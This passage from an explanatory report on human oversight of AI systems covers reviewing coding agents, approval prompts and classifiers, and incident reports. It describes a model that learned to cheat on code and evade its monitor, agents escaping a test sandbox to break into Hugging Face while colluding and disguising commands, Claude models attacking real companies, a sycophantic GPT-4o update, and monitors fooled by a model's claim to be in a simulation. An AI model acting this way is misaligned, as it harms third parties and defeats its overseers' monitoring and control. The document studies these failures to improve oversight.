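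Training can make a model's reasoning harder to follow even without penalising the model for revealing anything. Anwar and colleagues trained a larger model to reason briefly, which saves computation, and had an AI judge rate the reasoning for completeness and legibility from 0 to 4. After 200 training steps, the score on difficult science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 because the shorter reasoning left out steps that a reader needed.

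One proposal is a further stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the output. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. A chain of thought gets a higher reward if its own output is much more probable after it than after the others. Suppose an output has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average over all the samples. The reward, before adjusting for the output's length, is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If the reasoning is boilerplate that would fit any of the outputs, both probabilities are the same and the reward is ln 1 = 0. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular one. A second term limits how much training can change which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning, which discourages the model from giving old words a new private meaning.

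In the model that had learned to evade its monitor, this training reduced cheating from 86.3 to 26.6 per cent of programs and raised the share of cheating that the monitor caught from 1.4 to 37.4 per cent. In 1,000 programs, undetected cheats would fall from about 851 to about 167, mostly because the model cheated less. The monitor raised false alarms on 3.9 per cent of programs without cheating. Without the limiting term, it caught 54.5 per cent of the cheating but raised false alarms on 20.1 per cent of the rest.

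The improvement is large, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats. Anwar and colleagues also acknowledge that no training objective can rule out that a model has learned to produce reasoning that looks open while keeping the ability to conceal.

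## Field studies: how people supervise AI systems at work

Most people who oversee an AI system at work never see its activations, and they check its output alongside their other work. Field studies record how they do this. Researchers can count approvals, comments and reversals in a company's records, but the records don't include the correct answers, so researchers can rarely tell how many errors the overseer missed.

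### How developers check an agent's work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents in their jobs, 12 of them daily. In interviews of about an hour each, held in July and August 2025, they asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run. Thirteen of the developers had at least seven years' programming experience. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the developers, because developers at other companies were reluctant to discuss confidential work.

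Developers did much of their supervision before the agent started work. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed a plan with it and split the work into pieces small enough to test separately. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. They talked most about reviewing the finished code, and how strictly they reviewed it depended on the project. One developer, whose code had to fit into a larger system, read and approved every line, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

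Reviewing was hard because the developers hadn't written the code and understood it only superficially. When they asked the agent to fix one problem, it might also change something else, so they had to reread everything. They coped by checking something easier than the code.

| What developers relied on | What they took it to show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's plan | What the agent did | The agent departed from the plan halfway through |
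| Passing tests | The code is correct | A fault in a situation that no test covers |
| A quick skim of the code and the agent's summary | Nothing important is wrong | A wrong condition inside a sensibly named function |
| The agent's own judgement, in an unfamiliar language or field | The approach is sound | A mistake that only a specialist would recognise |

Dhanorkar and colleagues call these habits "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations". They argue that agents produce more than anyone can read, so an overseer who insisted on full awareness would never finish. They appeal to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and information settle for an option that is good enough. On this view, it is unrealistic for researchers to design oversight that depends on a person reading everything.

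The argument explains why competent people take shortcuts, but the study didn't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through, so it doesn't show that they are good enough. Some of the shortcuts are questionable, since Wen and colleagues found that wrong programs can pass the tests people think of. The interviewees had also seen agents ignore instructions, so an agent's plan may not match what it did. One interviewee said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," about a feature they had released in that programming language, which they had not known a month earlier.

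Relying on tests is the easiest of these habits to defend. One developer proposed that people take full responsibility for the test cases and treat the code as a black box. That would be reasonable where the tests cover everything the software is supposed to do. Checking the tests would still be difficult in places, but they would be shorter than the code. The study is less informative about long runs, since these developers mostly gave their agents small tasks.

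### What an approval rate can prove

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was built to ask users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97 per cent in August 2026. Sixty-two per cent of users had also at some point switched off the permission checks or set the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

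An approval rate of 97 per cent does not prove rubber-stamping, because a perfect overseer would have the same rate if 3 per cent of the requests deserved rejection. Suppose 1,000 requests include ten dangerous ones. One user reads them all and rejects the ten, plus 20 harmless ones that she would rather handle differently. Another user rejects 30 at random without reading any. Both approve 97 per cent, but the second user would stop, on average, fewer than one of the ten dangerous requests.

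The rejection rate does limit how many dangerous requests users can have caught. If 5 per cent of requests were dangerous, users who rejected only 3 per cent of all requests must have approved at least two in five of the dangerous ones. But nobody knows the true share of dangerous requests outside a controlled test. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code showed them, which suggests that they look harder at a plan than at a single command. But a user can reject a plan because she has changed her mind about what she wants, so that figure doesn't measure error detection either.

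To measure how often people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. They rejected the command in 143 sessions (13.6 per cent). An automated classifier, a model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions and blocks risky actions, stopped 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

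The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed, so requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands instead of the 937 that the classifier stopped alone. They caught 5 per cent of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15 per cent of those it blocked. They also blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

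These results are strong evidence that a person working through a stream of prompts is a poor check, but weaker evidence about careful engineers. The testers were not working on their own projects, so none of their own files were at risk. Anthropic was also testing its own product to support a decision to make it the default. It does not report how often the testers or the classifier rejected safe commands in this experiment. In a separate test on 10,000 of its employees' real actions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent.

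The classifier did somewhat worse on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, missing 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In these misses, it usually identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to clean up some code changes as permission to overwrite their history. Anthropic says the classifier is not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually checks every action.

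Anthropic made automatic review the default for most individual and small-team plans in August 2026. In Baum and Laux's terms, this changes the user's role from acting as a gate to holding a switch, because most actions now go ahead unless the user intervenes.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5 per cent for beginners. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users had stopped approving each step and started watching for problems.

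That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean the user caught an error. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), while in 17 per cent of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude sorted the interruptions into these categories, and Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the underlying conversations for privacy reasons. An agent that runs without asking also gives its user more chances to interrupt. The comparison is between people with different amounts of experience, so those who stayed for 750 sessions may have differed from the others from the start.

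A user can also step in when the agent asks her to. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Such requests save the user's attention only if the agent can detect its own uncertainty, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

### When code arrives faster than people can review it

Software companies have a second human check. Developers submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before the code joins the shared codebase. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

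The company succeeded, with the average active developer going from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. After allowing for changes that affected everybody in the same month, the researchers attribute a smaller increase, 1.46 times, to individual developers' use of AI. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level because the number of developers also grew. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many requests to handle. The median request also grew, from 35 to 61 changed lines.

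| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

Percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests was growing. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to roughly 99, a ninefold increase. The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month and handled the extra work by approving more requests without comment.

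The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat. He and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but it doesn't prove that the lost review was unnecessary. A change is reverted only if someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo it instead of repairing it. The measure misses security holes nobody has found and code that will be hard to maintain. The researchers also estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times, but they can't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. However, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the days after merging AI-written code.

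Results from public projects are less consistent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined pull requests from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of those without signs of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review.

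By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments than those from humans, and suggests that reviewers engaged with them more actively. More comments could also mean that the code needed more correction or the agent more instructions. None of these studies planted known faults in the code, so they can show how much review took place but not how well it worked.

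### Sending people the cases that need them

Companies can reduce the load on reviewers by limiting what agents do between checks. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in live or pilot use. In 68 per cent of the systems for which they had an answer, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Seventy-four per cent relied on people to evaluate the agent's work, though only 31 respondents answered that question. The sample came largely from the researchers' professional networks and dates from 2025, so the percentages may not describe agents in general. The researchers advise against treating them as fixed estimates.

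In twenty interviews, most teams reported having no set of test questions with known answers, partly because their tasks were hard to verify. An agent that prepares insurance approvals, for instance, may get its only feedback weeks later, as a financial loss or a delayed treatment. Some teams had another model score the agent's answers, then sent experts the low-scoring ones and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Without the random sample, the experts would not see wrong answers that the model had scored highly.

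Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a way of calculating how much human review such an arrangement needs. If c is the share of cases that the system handles alone, a is its accuracy on those cases and h is the reviewers' accuracy on the rest, then

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Suppose an agent is right on 72 of 100 cases and sends the 30 it is least sure about to a clinician who is right 90 per cent of the time. If those 30 include 20 of the agent's 28 errors, the agent gets 62 of the other 70 right and the clinician gets 27 of the 30 right, for a total of 89 per cent. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the 30 cases will include only about eight errors, and the total is about 77 per cent. With a clinician who is right only 70 per cent of the time, that total falls to 71 per cent, slightly worse than the agent alone.

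Chatrath and colleagues applied the method to 16 agent systems that audited patients' records, using 750 cases. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent, but needed different amounts of human review to qualify at 76 per cent reliability. People had to review 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's cases (294) and 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's (222).

The result is more informative about the agents than about human oversight, because the method lets evaluators assume a value for the reviewers' accuracy when nobody has measured it. A hospital can use the figures to decide how many cases to send to its clinicians, but not to predict whether the clinicians would judge them correctly. Chatrath and colleagues note that the cases sent for review may well be harder than average. They suggest reporting the lowest reviewer accuracy at which a system would still qualify, which a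 hospital could then check its own staff against.

Doctors have measured the outcome in breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on the riskier scans, marks on suspicious areas. They decided whom to call back for further tests.

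Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the standard group, with about the same rate of false alarms. The AI-supported group also required 44 per cent fewer readings. Gommers and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers, which women discover between screenings and which often indicate that screening missed something. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 1.76 in the standard group, so AI-supported screening found more cancers without missing more.

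Several features of screening probably helped. The radiologists could examine the scan directly instead of judging the AI's account of it, and they were already experts in the same narrow task. The AI reduced the amount they had to read, whereas at He and colleagues' company it doubled the load on each reviewer. Biopsies and later diagnoses show who was right, so a hospital can find out whether the arrangement works. A code reviewer may have none of these advantages. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it shows that the combination beat two radiologists without AI but not how much the radiologists added.

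### Whether automation wears down the overseer's skill

The radiologists in MASAI had learned to read mammograms without AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how such skills can fade without practice. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which is often the hardest. The operator must also take over when the system fails, but gets little practice because the system usually works. She must watch for rare failures too, although people find it hard to stay alert when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that highly reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

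Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate tasks to an agent get fewer chances to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and build up knowledge, all of which they need to judge its work. Beginners may never learn to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Companies can use people's approvals to train later models, so if tired or unskilled users approve bad actions, those models could learn to take more of them.

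Some of their evidence concerns attention more than skill. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's experiment happened within a single session, and a rest might have reversed it. They also rely on interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, one of whom, Samir Passi, is an author of both papers. Those interviews recorded shortcuts but did not test whether the developers had become worse at anything. To show a loss of skill, researchers need to measure people's unaided work before and after they use AI.

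*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without the system in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after.

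The drop is large for experienced doctors over a few months, and Bainbridge predicted this kind of loss. But the study included only 1,443 patients, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study was also observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload between the two periods could explain part of the drop. The doctors may also still have been able to search carefully but fallen out of the habit.

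The study also measured how well doctors found polyps without AI, which is not quite the same as overseeing an AI. The results bear directly on handovers, when a doctor has to take over from the AI, but their implications for catching the AI's errors are less certain. A doctor who finds fewer polyps unaided will probably notice fewer of the ones an AI misses, but the study didn't test this. The evidence that using coding agents causes lasting skill loss is weaker still, and Mitchell and colleagues' claim is best read as a well-motivated prediction.

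Their proposed remedies would be worthwhile even if the prediction were only partly right. They recommend that developers add pauses at important decisions and help users regain their understanding of what an agent is doing. They also recommend that employers rotate overseers, teach them to recognise fatigue and give them ways to keep practising the underlying work. Practice takes time from the output that many companies bought the AI to increase, so an employer who judges staff by merged pull requests has little reason to offer it.

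### Article 14 and Green's criticism

A law can require human oversight even when employers have little incentive to provide it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must make it possible for an overseer to do five things:

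- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm the match before anybody acts on it. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

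These duties were due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The earlier date is for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and some police work. The later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Most coding agents are in neither group, so Article 14 would not normally protect the developers described above from large numbers of approval prompts.

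Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. He also argues that such policies make flawed systems look acceptable. For example, a welfare agency that bought an unreliable fraud detector could answer critics by pointing out that a caseworker makes every final decision. If a family wrongly lost its benefits, the agency and the vendor could blame the caseworker.

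Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency went ahead.

The MASAI trial suggests that people can oversee some systems well. This counts against a blanket claim that human oversight fails, but it supports Green's proposal, since the trial produced the kind of evidence he wants from agencies. Article 14 already improves on rules that only name someone to sign off, because it also puts duties on the company that designs the system. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that such frameworks list what overseers must be able to do and contain little about whether they realistically can. Telling an overseer about automation bias may satisfy the wording of Article 14 without making her any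 less prone to it.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, starts from the premise that overseers are unreliable and argues that they should be supervised too. He borrows safeguards from democratic institutions, such as limited terms, collective decisions, a duty to give reasons and review by outsiders. These could reduce the harm done by a careless or biased overseer. They would help less where the task itself is too hard. For example, taking turns to approve 300 pull requests a month wouldn't enable reviewers to read them all.

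Green's critics can also argue that abolishing weak oversight would leave nobody with the authority to stop a system. He avoids this problem by asking for evidence. An employer could collect it easily by planting known errors, as Anthropic did with its testers. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or a limit on their false alarms.

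## Incident reports: what the overseers saw and when

An incident report, unlike a record of everyday work, starts from a known failure, so investigators can establish what people saw beforehand and what they did about it. But the company responsible usually writes the report and decides how much to publish.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Even a few days' delay mattered because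 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Before each release, experienced OpenAI staff chat with the new model to catch faults that automated tests might miss. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on different groups of users, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of those users' response and later called that decision "the wrong call".

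The user measurements were a poor check on this fault because they included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of rating. If users tend to approve of agreeable answers, as raters did in some of the preference data described earlier, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and users then rate it well in the test. The testers' unease was useful because it did not come from user ratings. OpenAI had changed several other things in the same update, so the new reward may not have been the only cause of the fault.

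The testers knew something was wrong, though not what, and they could only advise the people who had the power to stop the release. Those people had to weigh a vague feeling against favourable numbers. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so outsiders can't tell how much weight their unease deserved. The company has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

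### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the models as agents in an isolated environment, with some of their usual safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The agents got out onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

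OpenAI's staff had already seen parts of this behaviour. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives these dates:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity on the internal network. Responders traced it to the security test and found that agents had turned a shared software service into a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
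- On 5 July, another alert followed after the agents' heavy activity had knocked out the same service. Responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they knew about.
- On 7 July, the security tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day.
- On 19 July, an alert about unusual use of credentials led to the investigation that uncovered the attack.

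Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a language model that sorts the company's security signals helped flag it. Staff then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The intruder had spread through the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that they had not always done so before.

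Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, so the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role the following day.

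Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The failures differed by date. On 27 June, people noticed the behaviour and let it continue. They could have explained it innocently, because a test that asks agents to break into software will naturally set off security alerts. On 5 July, responders acted quickly but treated the problem as a compromised server. They repaired the server and then gave the same kind of agents another chance to get round the controls. Stopping the test in June would therefore have prevented the attack only if OpenAI had used the pause to find out what the agents were doing. From 8 to 19 July, the company appears not to have noticed the attack.

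Two groups of staff had seen the message board by the end of June, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the board's existence was not apparent to the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July. The four conditions for effective oversight describe a single person. In a company, one person may have the knowledge and another the power to act, and oversight fails if the knowledge doesn't reach the person who can act.

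The evidence was also fairly easy to read. One agent wrote in its chain of thought that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and continued. OpenAI later searched the reasoning from past training runs and found that agents had probed their surroundings without authorization more often as training went on. OpenAI's commercial products use an automatic reviewer to check risky actions, but it was not running during the security test. When OpenAI later ran it on records of the attack, preliminary results showed that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

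The outside investigators could confirm only part of this account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable", do much of the reading. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised some of its own commands. OpenAI maintains that the attempts it saw did not alter the logs its monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding unless the two statements refer to different records. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the earlier incidents in training, so the account of what staff knew in May, and why they did not act on it sooner, relies largely on OpenAI's own statements.

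### Anthropic's security tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July, staff began searching 141,006 test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). They stopped all security tests the same day and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had not known that the machines were connected to the internet, and Claude's instructions said they weren't.

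In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry, and the package ran on 15 real systems. The registry's automatic security system removed it after about an hour. An unreleased model broke into a third company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic notified its partner and the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then Anthropic had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

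The model actively worked for between 10 and 34 hours in each run, so somebody had time to intervene. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if it were on the real internet. Once people searched for such cases, they found three within a day, so the main problem was that nobody had been looking. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, objects that nothing in the company's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's review, which the company calls proactive, was voluntary but began two days after a competitor's disclosure.

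In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It happened in January 2026, but staff found it only in August, when they were collecting transcripts for METR and came across a set that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed more closely. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

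People could not have done that review. At one minute per transcript, 9.2 million transcripts would take more than 150,000 hours, or about 75 years of full-time work for one person. The reassuring result therefore depends on Claude's judgement of records of its own behaviour. The review did find the four known cases again, which is some evidence that the method works. But Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and these would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitors accepted this too.

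Mythos 5's reasoning had also influenced Anthropic's first report, which described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures because Claude had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. In the later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that its surroundings were real, and it had kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The unreleased model that had stopped by itself kept attacking in most of its reruns, so it looked less reassuring too.

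Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks. It also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. METR has access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees who may share confidential information, a broader scope than that of the OpenAI investigation.

### Detection, response and notification

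In another case, the Australian government waited much longer to hear of an incident involving a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The incident happened on 18 June 2026 and was discovered in August, but the government did not hear of it until 10 September, 12 weeks after the event and at least ten days after the discovery. By comparison, Anthropic took three days to contact the organisations in its first three incidents, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials. Until an organisation is told about an intrusion or detects it, it can't replace stolen credentials or check what else the intruder reached.

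| Case | Event | Detection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Released 24–25 April 2025 | Testers uneasy before release; problem clear by 27 April | Instructions changed 27 April; withdrawal began 28 April |
| Early signs at OpenAI | May to early July 2026 | Late May, 27 June and 5 July | Service taken offline 5 July; tests resumed 7 July |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI alert 19 July, link found 20 July | OpenAI began containment and told Hugging Face 20 July |
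| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April 2026 | 24 July | Tests stopped 23 July; organisations notified from 27 July |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | August | Affected parties notified, date not published |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August | Government told 10 September |

In Anthropic's cases, the overseers failed to notice the problems, and closer monitoring would probably have shortened the delay. It would have helped less with the GPT-4o update or on 27 June, when people already had a warning and decided to continue. They needed an agreed rule about which findings stop a release or a test, and somebody with the authority to apply it. Such a rule will also stop some harmless tests.

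### A maintainer who rejected malicious code

On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and run it without its security safeguards. Someone outside the test, the maintainer who decides which contributions an open-source project accepts, prevented harm by rejecting malicious code.

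The maintainer clearly had causal power, because a contribution to an open-source project normally doesn't affect the project's users until a maintainer accepts it. This makes the arrangement a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. The maintainer also showed self-control, at least on this occasion, by making a decision and following through.

The maintainer could examine the code directly and presumably knew the project well, which suggests good epistemic access. But the rejection alone doesn't show that the maintainer recognised an attack, because maintainers also reject code that is badly written or unnecessary. The maintainer probably had fitting intentions, given their obvious interest in protecting the project, though a wish to avoid extra work would have led to the same outcome. The case is good evidence for requiring human approval before code is merged, but weaker evidence that people can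 recognise malicious code.

In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5's malicious package was available to the public until an automatic system removed it, and it ran on 15 systems in about an hour. The maintainer's project, by contrast, was safe by default while the contribution waited for a decision, so the maintainer did not have to act quickly or know that an AI was involved.

### Incidents that nobody reports

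Incident reports can't show how often oversight fails, because they leave out the incidents that nobody noticed. The known cases could easily have been missed too. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, and the fourth incident was found while transcripts were being prepared for METR. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the organisations whose systems Claude had entered might still not know about it.

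The average known delay also likely understates the true average. Suppose ten incidents happen in January, and people discover five within a month and the other five after two years. Anyone studying the record in October would see only the first five and conclude that discovery takes less than a month. The same effect appeared on a small scale at Anthropic, where the discovery of a fourth incident in August raised the longest known delay from about three months to at least six.

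Successful oversight is under-reported too. A maintainer who rejects a bad contribution usually closes it without comment, and a tester whose warning delays a release may leave no public trace. The maintainer's decision became known because it happened during a government test that ended in a published report. Without counts of unnoticed failures or routine successes, nobody can calculate from these reports what share of harmful actions people stop. Experiments with planted errors can measure that share, but only for the kinds of error planted. Anthropic ran one such experiment by inserting dangerous commands into its testers' permission prompts.

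## Safety cases: how several imperfect checks combine

Developers usually put several checks on a model, such as a monitoring tool and a human reviewer. The value of a second check depends on how often it fails and on whether it fails on the same outputs as the first. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer misses 30 per cent of harmful outputs and a tool misses 10 per cent.

| Arrangement | Harmful outputs that get through, out of 100 |
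|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 30 |
| Tool alone | 10 |
| Either can stop an output, and their errors are independent | 3 |
| Either can stop an output, and the reviewer misses 60 per cent of what the tool misses | 6 |
| Either can stop an output, and the reviewer misses everything the tool misses | 10 |
| The reviewer sees only what the tool flags and makes the final decision | 37 |

If the reviewer's errors are independent of the tool's, she catches seven of the ten harmful outputs that the tool missed. If their errors are correlated, meaning that she tends to miss the same outputs as the tool, she catches fewer. In the worst case she catches none of the ten, so her review adds nothing, even though she still catches 70 per cent of harmful outputs overall.

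The last arrangement is worse than either check alone, because an output gets through if either check misses it. The tool flags 90 harmful outputs and the reviewer upholds 70 per cent of those, so together they stop only 63. Companies still work this way because nobody can read everything a model produces.

False alarms make the reviewer's task harder when harmful outputs are rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 outputs are harmful, and the tool flags nine of them along with 5 per cent of the sound ones, or about 50. Fewer than one flag in six is then correct. If a second automated check kept 90 per cent of the correct flags and 10 per cent of the false ones, the reviewer would see about eight harmful outputs and five sound ones. Her task would be much easier, but about two of the ten harmful outputs would never reach her.

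### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A developer that relies on several checks has to explain why they are enough together. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases.

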